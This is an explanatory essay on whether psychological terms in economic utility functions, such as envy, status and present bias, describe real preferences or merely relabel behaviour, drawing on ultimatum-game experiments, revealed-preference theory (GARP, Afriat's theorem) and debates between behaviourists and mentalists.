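# How to tell whether a psychological term in a utility function describes a preference or only relabels behaviour

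## Utility functions and the psychological terms added to them

In economics, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. In most economic models, it depends only on a person's own money or consumption. Behavioural economists, who bring findings from psychology into such models, add psychological terms, which are parts of the function named after a motive or a failing, such as envy, status or weak self-control. Critics say that many of these terms only rename the behaviour that economists fitted them to. Defenders say that the terms describe what people want, and that experiments could disprove these descriptions.

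A stranger offers a woman 2 out of 10 units of money and proposes to keep the other 8. If she accepts, they split the money this way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. She refuses, giving up the 2 units she could have had.

Economists call this the ultimatum game, and refusals like hers are common. Camerer and Loewenstein (2002), in *Behavioral Economics*, report that people reject offers of 20% or less about half the time, even when the sum is $400 or several weeks' wages. The players are anonymous and play once, so the responder cannot be building a reputation for toughness. The rules are also simple, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. The result is robust. According to a review by Fehr and Charness (2024), *Social Preferences*, experimenters have repeated this game and its relatives dozens of times or more, and proposers often expect refusals, so responders receive roughly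 40% of the money on average.

A person who cared only about her own money would take the 2 units. To maintain that people who refuse them are choosing what they prefer, an economist needs a utility function in which both players getting nothing has a higher utility than a split of 2 and 8. Such a function is easy to write down, but there is dispute over what we learn by doing so.

### What the numbers represent

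A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes based on a person's preferences among them. Suppose that for any two outcomes, she can say which she prefers or that she is indifferent (economists call this completeness). Suppose also that if she likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, she likes A at least as well as C (transitivity). Then she can rank any finite list of outcomes, with ties allowed, and we can number the outcomes to match her ranking. A utility function represents her preferences if it gives A at least as high a number as B exactly when she likes A at least as well as B.

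Many different functions represent the same choices equally well. For the responder, we can assign 1 to refusing and 0 to accepting, or 1,000 and −3. The larger gap does not mean a stronger feeling, because only the order of the numbers matters. Utility did once refer to feelings, as in Jeremy Bentham's version, which was about pleasure and pain. Camerer and Loewenstein recount that economists around 1900 were unhappy with this hedonism and doubted the psychology of their day, so they began to remove both from economics.

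Some models need utility numbers that do more than rank outcomes. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice between gambles, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so one can't freely replace the numbers with others that preserve the ranking. The numbers still need not measure satisfaction. *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (Moscati, 2023) distinguishes a function that expresses how much satisfaction each outcome would bring from the function that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from preferences between gambles. One can curve upwards where the other curves downwards.

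Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1948 that individuals "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and that it does not matter whether psychologists find any sign of the calculation. An as-if model is meant to reproduce people's choices, whether or not people do the calculation it contains.

### Three terms

The simplest way to account for the refusal is to take the responder's own money and subtract a penalty for having less than the other person:

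U = x − α · max(y − x, 0)

Here x is her money, y is the other person's, and α (alpha) is the weight on falling behind. With α = 0, she gets 2 from accepting and 0 from refusing, so she accepts. With α = 0.5, accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, and refusing, which leaves both with nothing, is still worth 0, so she refuses. An α of 0.5 means she chooses as if each unit by which she trails were a loss of half a unit of her own money, whether or not she feels bad about trailing. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequity aversion includes this penalty and another, usually smaller, for having more than others.

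For status, one can take consumption and add a term for rank:

U = c + s · R

where c is what a person consumes, R is the share of other people who consume less, and s is the weight on rank. Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, define status in this way, as a person's rank in the consumption of one good that others can compare. Each person's best level of spending then depends on everyone else's, and in their model everybody ends up spending inefficiently much on the status good. But "status" could as well mean how far one is ahead or behind, and the choice is not a detail. In *Cardinal Sins?*, a study of conspicuous consumption, the effect of greater inequality when people care about the size of the gaps is directly opposed to its effect when they care about rank. So the word "status" tells a reader rather little until the formula stands next to it.

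The formula for self-control takes present utility and adds beta times discounted later utility:

U = u₀ + β · (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The u's are the utilities of today, tomorrow and so on. The factor δ (delta), which is very close to 1, slightly reduces the weight on utility for each further day of delay. The factor β (beta) reduces the weight on every day after today by the same proportion. Economists call a β below 1 present bias. A person with present bias may plan in January to do a job on the first of April, then put it off when the day comes. Temptation models, a rival family, instead subtract the effort of resisting temptation from utility.

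The best-known justification for this approach comes from Matthew Rabin, who wrote in *Psychology and Economics* (1998) that "psychological research can teach us about the true form of the function U(x)". On this view, economists can investigate the form of the utility function much as they would the shape of a demand curve, and psychologists already have some of the evidence.

### The charge

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, quote that sentence as an admission that Rabin expects psychology to supply only new inputs for the utility function. This is unfair to Rabin's article, whose abstract also covers biased beliefs and the ways in which it is misleading to picture people as maximising anything stable. It is partly fair as a description of much of the work that followed. Berg and Gigerenzer summarise that work in a mock equation, which ends with a question mark: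 neoclassical economics (the traditional theory of consistent, self-interested maximisers) plus "new parameters with psychological names" equals behavioural economics.

Part of their complaint is about realism. They say that nobody who receives a mean offer lists the options, weighs the benefit of the money against the cost of falling behind, and picks the option with the higher score. Moscati agrees, but argues that the same objection applies to the simple rules of thumb that Gigerenzer prefers. One such rule, for choosing between gambles, applies only if neither gamble has an expected value at least twice that of the other, and people do not work that out in their heads either. Moscati concludes that all these models are as-if models, and he sees no harm in that. The realism complaint matters less for the present question than it may seem to, because the responder can dislike coming off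 worse without doing any arithmetic, just as she can prefer tea to coffee without assigning numbers to them.

A more serious objection is that the explanation is circular. The economist says that someone refused an offer because she has a social preference, a concern for how her payoff compares with the other person's, but infers that preference from the refusal. Berg and Gigerenzer call the content of the Fehr–Schmidt model "barely more than a circular explanation" because equal splits and refusals imply non-zero weights on the social terms, and the economist then attributes the behaviour to social preferences. They object to the beta formula in the same way, because an estimate of β that differs from 1 counts as confirmation of both the model and a psychological bias towards the present.

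They also argue that better fit alone proves little, because an extra parameter never worsens the fit to the data one already has. Their example is cumulative prospect theory, a behavioural model of choice between gambles with five adjustable parameters. The model predicted the majority's choice in 99% of cases when its parameters were tuned to a set of 100 pairs of gambles, but in 75% when it used the values that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had estimated in their original 1992 study. A rule of thumb with no adjustable parameters predicted 85%. Gigerenzer helped devise that rule, so he is not a neutral judge of the comparison, but the model's fall from 99% to 75% does not depend on it.

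### The selfish model as a special case

The defenders' first answer is that the new models include the old ones as special cases. If α is 0 in the envy formula, the person cares only about her own money. If s is 0, rank drops out, and if β is 1, the model reduces to standard discounting. Camerer and Loewenstein see this as an advantage because an economist can test the behavioural model against the standard one by estimating the parameter. Rabin (2002), in *A Perspective on Psychology and Economics*, goes further and wants economists to stop keeping the classical assumptions as the default until somebody disproves them. He wants economists to treat those assumptions as particular parameter values in a more general model and use data to determine which values fit best.

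Berg and Gigerenzer grant that nesting one model inside another allows a clean test of the smaller one, and the selfish model can fail that test. The test can't show that the term added to the selfish model is named correctly. An estimate of α well above 0 shows that something besides her own money influenced the responder, but it need not be envy.

An experiment that Rabin describes from his work with Gary Charness shows that an envy weight can include other motives. Player B chose between $7.50 for A and $3.75 for herself, or $4.00 each. When B faced only this choice, about 60% took the equal split. In another version, A had first turned down a guaranteed $5.50 each to let B decide, plainly hoping for the $7.50, and about 90% took the equal split. B's options were the same in both versions, so no fixed formula based on payoffs alone can explain the difference. Rabin's interpretation is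 that people retaliate against what they take to be bad intentions. An economist who saw only the second version and fitted an envy weight to it would have counted some of that retaliation as envy.

Rabin also answers the complaint that with psychology "you can explain anything". He notes that economists said the same of game theory, and that behavioural economists reuse a handful of principles rather than inventing a new one for each anomaly. Rabin (2013), in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, turns this habit into a rule that models should be "portable extensions of existing models", with the earlier theory and the new assumption as different values of the same parameters. Portability answers the circularity charge better than nesting does, provided that the estimated values carry over too. Very little carries over if economists use the word "envy" in each experiment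 but estimate α afresh each time.

### Four things a fitted term may be

Suppose an economist chooses α = 0.5 for the responder after seeing her refuse the 2 units. The number may only relabel her behaviour, describing it in the language of preference without ruling out anything she might have done instead. If she had accepted, the economist could have chosen α = 0.2 and called her tolerant. A single refusal cannot show that a weight chosen afterwards to explain it is more than a relabelling. This conclusion concerns the term and the evidence for it, and leaves open whether she is in fact intensely envious.

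The same number may instead be a useful summary that predicts her choices. With α fixed at 0.5, she should accept an offer of 3 out of 10, since accepting gives her a utility of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 and refusing gives her 0. If such forecasts keep coming out right on offers that weren't used to choose α, that is enough reason to keep the term in the model, as Friedman would have agreed, even if nothing in her mind corresponds to it.

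Rabin sees a preference in the ordinary sense when someone gives up $8 to punish a person who wanted to split $100 into 92 and 8. She knows what both options bring and picks the one she likes better. He compares her with somebody who accepts the $8 and spends it on a film about revenge. No economist would question the film-goer's motive, though he also ends up without the money. The comparison is fair, and it shows that economists had been suspicious of unselfish tastes while accepting selfish ones without question. It also shows that "he likes such films" is as empty as "she dislikes unfairness" if the only evidence for either is a single choice.

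Finally, the term may describe a systematic mistake. Perhaps the responder has learned from dealings with neighbours and colleagues that refusing a bad offer benefits her, and refuses out of habit even where it cannot. If this were explained to her, she might wish she had taken the money. Rabin finds such explanations bizarre for a choice between two simple options, but he does not dismiss mistakes in general. The working-paper version of his survey, Rabin (1997), *Psychology and Economics*, treats systematic errors in pursuing one's preferences as a more radical challenge to economics than a change in the preferences themselves. The beta formula is harder to classify than the refusal. Berg and Gigerenzer mention a proposal by Ted O'Donoghue and Rabin to tax potato chips and subsidise carrots as a remedy for weak willpower. If β below 1 is a mistake, the tax may help people eat as they themselves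 want to, but if the extra weight on today is part of what they want, the tax makes them pay more for it.

A mistake that recurs in the same form predicts behaviour just as well as a preference does. Success on new data can therefore show that a term does more than relabel behaviour, without showing that the person values anything the term describes. The following steps are ways to decide between the four readings. They begin with what a preference is, because economists and philosophers disagree about that too.

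## Decide what a preference is and what may count as evidence for it

Suppose that the envy formula with α = 0.5 reproduced every choice the responder ever made, and every choice she would have made if given the opportunity. According to behaviourism, the view in this debate that preferences are patterns of choice, the formula could not misdescribe her preferences. Mentalism holds that preferences are mental states, so an economist who used the formula could still be wrong about them, because the responder may have refused offers only on principle, without minding that someone else had more.

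Economists never see the whole pattern of choices, and several formulas may fit the part they do see. Perhaps the responder dislikes the other person having any money, whatever the gap, so that her utility is x − y/3. She then refuses 2 out of 10, because 2 − 8/3 is below 0, and accepts 3, because 3 − 7/3 is above 0. The envy formula predicts the same choices. When she is behind, x − 0.5(y − x) equals 1.5(x − y/3), so both formulas rank those outcomes the same way. They differ once she is ahead, where the envy penalty disappears but the spite penalty of y/3 remains. Behaviourists and mentalists would both want to see her choices there. They disagree about whether anything is left to discover when no possible choice could separate two descriptions.

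### Preferences as patterns of choice

Guala, in *Preferences*, traces behaviourism in economics to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer demand by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Samuelson needed only the restriction that someone who selects one bundle of goods over another does not also select the other over the first. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, he did not want economics to rest on utility because economists widely thought it unmeasurable. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the restriction and showed that consumers who satisfy it choose as if they maximised some utility function, so a programme meant to remove utility from economics gave economists better ways to derive it from choices.

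The most radical modern defence of behaviourism in economics is *The Case for Mindless Economics*, by Gul and Pesendorfer (2005). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it. The first is that only choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory. The second is that a theory has no content beyond its implications for choice, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory. The third is that economists should write their theories as representations of choice, ideally as the maximisation of something.

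Psychology may still suggest a formula. The blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes the essay on economists' common practice of using psychological insights "as inspiration for economic modeling", a practice that the essay's authors follow in their own model of temptation. Once the formula exists, though, its name plays no further role. A behaviourist can therefore readily accept the charge of relabelling, since "envy" is a label for a pattern of choices and the only question worth asking is which choices that pattern excludes.

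A 2006 Econlib post criticises the essay overall but accepts its best point, that results in one field cannot contradict results in another if the two study different things, just as a study of cats cannot refute a theorem about prime numbers. But psychologists who study why people refuse low offers still seem to be studying the same thing as economists. Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, objects that defining economics as the study of choice data sets a boundary without giving any evidence for it.

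Camerer also disputes that the language of preferences, beliefs and constraints is always adequate. American tourists in London look left as they step off the kerb. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that a "subjective constraint" may make the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming unavailable to them. Camerer replies that nothing stops the tourists from looking right. Psychologists class this as a Stroop mistake, after a test in which people must name the colour of the ink but tend to read out the word instead. Practice makes such mistakes rarer, and mental load makes them more common. Economic vocabulary can therefore relabel behaviour too, and calling the strategy "unavailable" does little more than that until someone adds predictions about when the mistake becomes more or less common.

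### Preferences as states of mind

Dietrich and List think that the behaviourist confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. Physicists accept that electrons exist because of the traces they leave in a cloud chamber. Similarly, an economist may use only choices as evidence and still hold that they are evidence of something else, as the phrase "revealed preference" suggests.

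Dietrich and List argue that the best theories of economic decisions all contain something that plays the role of a preference, in that it moves the agent to act. Scientists treat what their best theories posit as real unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories, and economists, they argue, should do the same. But they expressly reject the idea that economists should replace talk of preferences with talk of neurons.

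The argument supports preferences better than it supports envy. The theories share a ranking of outcomes, and a psychological term is one of several ways to write a ranking down. As long as the responder is behind, x − y/3 describes the same ranking without referring to the gap between x and y. One can therefore accept every premise and still have no reason to think that α measures anything in the responder.

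Daniel Hausman, as Beck presents him, defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, which is a person's ranking of one option against another in the light of everything she takes to matter. On that definition, the responder's preference is her ranking of getting nothing above a split of 2 and 8. Her dislike of falling behind, if she has it, is one of the considerations that went into that ranking. Nobody can choose against a preference that already includes every consideration, so "she refused because she preferred to" explains very little. Beck accepts this for single choices, but thinks a utility function that accounts for a large set of choices is more informative because it rules out any mechanism in the person that could have produced only some of them.

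### Choice alone is not enough

Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he believes Vesuvio is closed, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he likes it better. In this example of Guala's, the two men make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. A refusal in the ultimatum game can be ambiguous in the same way. A responder who wrongly believes she will meet the same proposer again may refuse an offer of 2 in the hope of getting 5 next time, even if she doesn't mind getting less than the proposer.

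The behaviourist can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances, so a preference for Vesuvio is a pattern of going there when one believes it is open. Guala thinks this is sensible science but defeats the purpose of the behaviourist programme, which was supposed to do without unobservable mental states. Economists also can't infer the beliefs from behaviour unless they already know the preferences.

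Johanna Thoma has defended a more modest version, which Beck describes and argues against. Thoma accepts that beliefs are mental states but still treats preferences as patterns of choice. In her view, economists should describe the options as the person believes them to be, and include a feature whenever believing it is present or absent would change the person's choice. They don't need to explain why it would. In the ultimatum game, they should include the other person's share if it affects the responder's answer, whether through envy, anger or principle.

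Beck objects that a feature changes someone's choices because her preferences respond to it, so Thoma has reintroduced motives under another name. That conclusion seems hasty, because an experimenter can vary the other person's share and see the refusals change without knowing why. Thoma's version withstands the objection, though it is no longer a theory based on choice alone.

Thoma also argues against the mentalists. A woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist must treat "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting" as separate options. People rarely form such detailed attitudes before choosing a drink, so Thoma doubts that the rankings in economic models are states of mind. Beck answers that the preference may be the whole mechanism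 that leads her to choose coffee on some days and tea on others, most of which operates outside her awareness. If economists watched her only on quiet days, a function that always ranks coffee first would fit everything they saw but would still be wrong about that mechanism. This is true, but a behaviourist who counts the choices she would make on other days can say the same, so the example is an argument against inferring preferences from past choices alone.

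### Agents with nothing to envy

Behaviourists have a stronger case when the agents have no human psychology. Guala reports that laboratory mice that must work for different kinds of water follow a well-defined demand curve, and that hermit crabs under electric shocks leave a poor shell more readily than a good one. Economists apply the same models to firms and committees.

Guala gives two examples of cyclic choice. A buyer compares three cars in pairs on comfort, speed and price, and to save effort she always picks the car that wins on two of the three criteria. If the rankings on the three criteria differ in the right way, she picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A hiring committee of three, voting on candidates two at a time, can produce the same kind of cycle even though each member has a consistent ranking. No utility function can represent either pattern. The buyer's cycle comes from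 a mental shortcut and the committee's from a voting rule, which has to change if the committee's cycle is to be broken. Guala concludes that a preference is a disposition to choose, given certain beliefs, and that quite different mechanisms can underlie it, some psychological and some not.

Mentalists such as Dietrich and List can reply that a state which plays the role of a preference is to that extent mental, whatever it consists of. Guala thinks this makes it too easy for a state to count as mental. When behavioural economists ask their colleagues to take psychology seriously, they mean the study of how people come to have their preferences, and a definition that counts a committee's disposition as mental involves no such study.

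An envy formula can predict a company's choices even if nobody there feels envy. Suppose a company's statutes forbid it to accept less than a quarter of the gains from any joint venture. Let S be the total gains and x the company's share. When the company's share is the smaller one, the envy formula with α = 0.5 values it at x − 0.5(S − 2x), or 2x − 0.5S, which is above 0 exactly when x is more than a quarter of S. The formula therefore predicts the company's decision on every offer except one of exactly a quarter, where it implies indifference. The woman who refuses 2 out of 10 may still feel envy, but the formula's fit with her choice cannot be the reason for saying that she does.

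An economist therefore has to decide whether the term describes a disposition or its cause. "She would rather have nothing than get 2 while someone else gets 8" describes a disposition, which her choices can establish once her beliefs are known. "She would rather have nothing because she minds being behind" states a cause, and establishing that takes more evidence. Whether the preference deserves to be satisfied is a separate question.

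### The sum that nobody does

Berg and Gigerenzer's complaint about unrealistic arithmetic applies only to an economist who claims that the responder calculates the envy formula. Saying that the responder does this unconsciously does not help the economist. Moscati points out that the only possible evidence for an unconscious calculation is that it accounts for her choices, which is also the only evidence for an as-if model.

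Without that claim, the formula only describes a ranking of outcomes. It does so equally well whether the responder follows the company's rule of refusing anything below a quarter or finds some offers insulting and others tolerable. Some economists want more from their models. Dietrich and List quote Peter Wakker, who asks that the parameters have plausible psychological interpretations and that the processes in the model match those in the person. Anyone who presents α as a measurement of envy has to meet these requirements, so the complaint does apply to them.

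Moscati also argues that people may not have a stable ranking at all, an objection that the appeal to rankings does not answer so easily. In experiments on preference reversal, people appear to prefer one gamble when asked one way and the other gamble when asked in a second way that ought to be equivalent. People also seem more averse to risk when they insure their homes than when they insure their cars. If a responder's α also depended on how the experimenter put the question, there would be no single order of outcomes for the formula to represent. Moscati concludes that economists should keep using psychological notions without supposing that they exist in the decision maker's mind, which he calls "as-if mentalism". For envy, at least, researchers can investigate whether it exists there.

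### Asking, timing, watching and scanning

Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that even standard economics has content that no choice procedure can reveal, and that economists already make meaningful use of other evidence. Camerer wants more of this other evidence for the practical purpose of narrowing down competing models. Theorists are so good at producing models that about a dozen explain the Ellsberg paradox, the finding that people avoid bets with unknown odds. Measurements of how people decide could rule some out faster than further choices alone.

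The easiest way to get evidence is to ask people why they chose as they did. Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when the bowl holds a large, a medium and a small one, and the small apple when the large one is gone. At home he takes the largest. No fixed ranking of apples fits his choices at the party. Dietrich and List give several explanations that would fit, among them a norm of politeness and a wish for approval, and note that a truthful guest would give a different reason under each. A responder could likewise say that the gap bothered her, or that the proposer's nerve did, but if she says "it was unfair", she may mean either. People also dislike admitting envy, and they do not always know why they acted.

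Response times show how hard a decision was. If the responder weighs her money against the gap, she should hesitate longest over offers near a quarter of the total, where the two almost cancel. But someone who has to work out whether an offer falls below a quarter would slow down over the same offers.

An experimenter can track a player's eyes, or hide the amounts in boxes that she opens with a mouse, to learn whether she looked at the other person's payoff before refusing an offer. If she never looked and could not have worked it out, an aversion to the gap between the payoffs can't explain her refusal. This test doesn't work in the ordinary ultimatum game, because anyone who knows the total and her own share can work out the other person's. If she does look, she may be envious, generous or just curious.

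Brain measurements can help predict choices. Camerer cites a study he conducted with Ming Hsu and others, in which people whose choices showed a weaker aversion to unknown odds also had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers extended that relationship to patients with damage to this region and predicted a value of 0.85 for the parameter representing the aversion. The value estimated from the patients' choices was 0.82. This is only one match for one parameter, but it answers the objection that economists can learn nothing from scans about the numbers in their models.

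Brain scans showed activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when people evaluated unusually low ultimatum offers, and when two groups of researchers disrupted the region with magnetic pulses, people accepted more of these offers. An economist who fitted the envy formula to those choices would report a smaller α. But the increase in acceptances doesn't show whether the pulses made the responders less envious, left the envy intact but weakened their ability to act on it, or interfered with a rule about fairness.

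Measurements are more useful in combination when rival explanations predict different combinations. Camerer and two colleagues studied a game in which one player knows a fact and sends a message about it to another player, whom the sender may gain by misleading. Inexperienced senders are more honest than the theory predicts, perhaps because they feel guilty about lying or because they find it difficult to work out how much to lie. If they feel guilty, they should look at the other player's payoff, and their pupils should widen when they deceive. If they find the lie difficult to work out, their pupils should also widen, but they should not look much at the other player's payoff. The researchers tentatively favoured difficulty. An economist who had only the messages could have fitted a guilt term to them.

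## Find out which choices the model rules out

Behaviourists and mentalists can agree that a utility function is informative only if some choice would contradict it. The loosest form of utility maximisation fails this test, because one can always construct a function that fits what a person did.

### A function that fits any behaviour

List every situation that a person has faced and what she chose in each. Treat the same option in two situations as two different outcomes, so that tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday are as distinct as tea and coffee. Then define

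U(option, situation) = 1 if she chose that option in that situation, and 0 otherwise.

In every situation, the option she took has a utility of 1 and every option she passed up has a utility of 0, so she maximised U each time. If she had chosen differently, the economist would have assigned the ones and zeros differently, and she would have maximised that function instead. The function cannot predict what she will do next, because the economist can fill in its values only after she has chosen. The same construction works for reward functions, the counterpart of utility functions in machine learning.

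The proof depends on including the choice situation in the description of each outcome. The car buyer's cycle is X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. If the outcomes are just the three cars, her utility function has to satisfy U(X) > U(Y) > U(Z) > U(X), which would make U(X) greater than itself. If "X when Y was on offer" and "X when Z was on offer" are different outcomes, and likewise for Y and Z, there are six outcomes. Each appears in only one comparison, so there is no cycle.

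Splitting one car is enough to remove the cycle. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, does this for a similar cycle by dividing Z into Z1 and Z2. If Z1 is the Z she compared with Y and Z2 is the Z she compared with X, then utilities of 4 for Z2, 3 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z1 fit all three choices. A defender of the model needs only some difference between the two Zs to justify the split, perhaps in their timing or in what the buyer knew.

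### What a fixed description forbids

Now suppose X, Y and Z remain the same three outcomes throughout, and the buyer chooses one car from each pair and one from all three. She can do this in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. There are only six ways to rank three cars without ties, and each produces one pattern of choices, so assuming that she follows a single ranking rules out the other 18. With four cars and a choice from every group of two or more, there are 24 rankings and 20,736 possible patterns.

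Economists often see what people buy at different prices but seldom see anyone choose from every subset of a list. The usual test for purchase data is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Bundle A is directly revealed preferred to bundle B if the person bought A when she could have afforded B. It is indirectly revealed preferred to B if a chain of such comparisons leads from A to B. If A is revealed preferred to B in either way, GARP rules out her buying B when A would have cost less than she had to spend.

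Suppose a person divides a budget of 5 between her own payoff and someone else's. When a unit for herself costs 1 and a unit for the other person costs 2, she buys 1 unit for herself and 2 for the other, written (1, 2). When the prices are 2 and 1, she buys (2, 1). Each purchase uses up the budget, but (2, 1) would have cost only 4 at the first prices, and (1, 2) would have cost only 4 at the second.

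No utility function that increases in both payoffs fits these two choices. At the first prices, she could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining 1 on another unit for herself, which makes (3, 1). She chose (1, 2), so (1, 2) must have at least as much utility as (3, 1), and therefore more than (2, 1). At the second prices, she chose (2, 1) when she could have had (1, 3), so (2, 1) must have at least as much utility as (1, 3), and therefore more than (1, 2), which contradicts the first result.

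Sydney Afriat proved a theorem in 1967, which Hal Varian later put in terms of GARP, showing that nothing else can go wrong. If a finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, increasing utility function that rationalises them, meaning that every purchase was the best one available. If the purchases violate GARP, there is no increasing function that does so. Afriat's method is to look for a utility number Uₜ for each purchase t and a positive number λₜ (lambda), the value of extra budget at that moment, such that for every pair of purchases

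Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ · (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − amount spent at t).

In the example, both brackets equal 4 − 5 = −1, so the method requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. No positive values of λ₁ and λ₂ satisfy both inequalities.

The word "increasing" is essential because a function that gives every bundle the same number fits all possible purchases. Under such a function, no alternative is ever better than what the person bought. To rule out any choices, a model therefore needs some restriction on the function as well as a fixed description of the outcomes.

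### Students who give money away

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether generosity is consistent in this sense. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. A typical task was to divide 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if passed on. Each point was worth 10 cents. The number of tokens and their values varied, and students gave up between a quarter of a point and four points for each point the other student received. Most students did eight tasks, and 34 did eleven. The experimenters then picked one task at random and paid both students accordingly.

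Eighteen students broke at least one consistency axiom, but for most of them a tiny change in one choice would have removed the problem. Andreoni and Miller measure how serious a violation is with an index of how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. The person in the worked example scores 0.8. Only three students scored below the threshold of 0.95, and the lowest score was 0.83. By this standard, just over 98% of the students behaved as if they maximised an increasing utility function over the two payoffs.

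The subjects could easily have violated the axioms. When Andreoni and Miller simulated people who choose at random, 78% violated them when given eight budgets and 95% when given eleven. Andreoni and Miller also cite an experiment with ordinary consumer goods in which 30–50% of the subjects violated GARP.

The result shows that some utility function fits each consistent student's choices, but GARP cannot identify which function or the student's motive. Forty students kept everything, twenty-five always equalised the payoffs, and eleven gave the tokens to whoever could get more points for them. A different simple formula fits each group, and the formula for the students who kept everything contains no altruism.

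Andreoni and Miller then estimated functions for the remaining students and used the whole set to predict behaviour elsewhere. For an earlier experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, their estimates implied a cooperation rate between 6% and 22%. The actual rate was 20%. The predicted range is wide, but the functions had been fitted to a different task.

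Envy is hard to detect with budgets like these, because an envious person who is free to keep all the tokens will do so, just like a selfish one. The 34 students in the last session therefore also faced tasks with a fixed division of the tokens. In one task, the student held 10 tokens and the other person held 130, and the student chose how many cents each token would be worth, from 0 to 10. A lower value reduced both payoffs but narrowed the gap between them. Eight students (23%) chose less than 10 cents in at least one of these tasks, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the other person. An increasing utility function rules out those choices, although it had fitted nearly everyone's choices about giving.

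### Who may redescribe an outcome

Sen's dinner guest, who switched from the medium apple to the small one once the large one was gone, violated the contraction property, which requires that someone who picks an option from a set also pick it from any subset that contains it. One can save the property by treating "the medium apple, leaving a larger one" and "the medium apple, leaving only a smaller one" as separate outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that rescues of this kind are logically trivial. The two bowls then have no outcome in common, so the property holds only because it never applies.

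Describing the apples by rank works better. The guest then takes the second-largest apple from both bowls, and taking the largest from a bowl of four would contradict this description.

In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She has learned something about him from the longer menu. If she declined for that reason, she should also decline a plain invitation to tea once a friend has told her about the cocaine. Redescribing the outcome as "tea with a man who keeps cocaine" therefore has a testable consequence.

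Baccelli and Mongin discuss the philosopher John Broome's general rule that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. By this rule, the woman may treat the two cups of tea as different outcomes, since it is reasonable to care about the company one keeps. It is harder to see why a car should be worth more because the alternative was Y rather than Z, so the car buyer's cycle would be a real inconsistency.

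The philosopher James Dreier objected that a good reason for a choice may not be the person's own reason. The guest might have taken the medium apple through confusion, and explaining his choice as politeness would then excuse a real mistake. Baccelli and Mongin prefer a rule based on the distinctions the person actually cares about, although they doubt that these can always be discovered by asking.

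Broome's rule is meant for judging whether people are rational, and a model that predicts choices need not meet it. People may have silly but regular concerns, such as a dislike of the third item on any list. An economist may include such a concern if she specifies it before looking at the choices she wants to predict.

A problem devised by Maurice Allais shows how much a model's predictions depend on stating a concern explicitly. A person chooses between gambles A and B, and then between C and D. Each gamble pays a prize, in millions of old French francs, that depends on which of 100 numbered balls she draws.

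| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought a person could reasonably choose A and then D. But balls 12–100 pay the same under A and B, and the same under C and D. According to the sure-thing principle, part of the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, the person should ignore those balls. The remaining columns are identical in the two problems, so she should choose either A and C or B and D.

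A popular way to rescue the theory is to relabel the prize for ball 11 as "0 with regret" under B and "0 without regret" under D. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that with such freedom "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Amos Tversky later warned that without constraints the theory becomes empty. Baccelli and Mongin ask what happens if one works out the regret for every ball by comparing each prize with what the other gamble would have paid on that ball. When ball 11 comes up, the person has missed 100 under both B and D, so the regret is the same. A criterion that minimises the largest regret therefore never produces Allais's pair of choices.

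Regret explained the choices only as long as nobody had said how to calculate it. Disappointment does produce them, because it compares the prize with what the same gamble might have paid on other balls. Getting nothing is worse under B, where the average prize is 139, than under D, where it is 50. But a person who makes that comparison takes balls 12–100 into account, so she violates the principle that the relabelling was supposed to save.

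Baccelli and Mongin conclude that we should judge a redescription by the theory it leads to. In a reply, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he would rather keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function. Both approaches need some basis for their restrictions.

### Is utility maximisation unfalsifiable?

In *Rational fools*, first published in 1977, Sen (2015) criticises a "definitional egoism" that makes people selfish whatever they do. If everything a person chooses counts as serving her interests, then the thief and the donor are both egoists, and we learn nothing about either by calling them that. Sen wanted economists to allow for commitment, which can lead someone to act on a principle at the expense of her own welfare. If we use the function that assigns 1 to every choice and call its values "her interests", we can't distinguish commitment from self-interest.

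Hodgson makes a similar complaint about the whole theory. He separates the claim that people maximise their explicit payoffs, usually money, from the claim that they maximise utility. Experiments such as the ultimatum game have refuted the first claim, but he thinks no evidence could refute the second, because nobody can observe utility. If someone prefers a gamble worth $4 on average to one worth $5, an economist can always say she is maximising utility by supposing that she enjoys losing.

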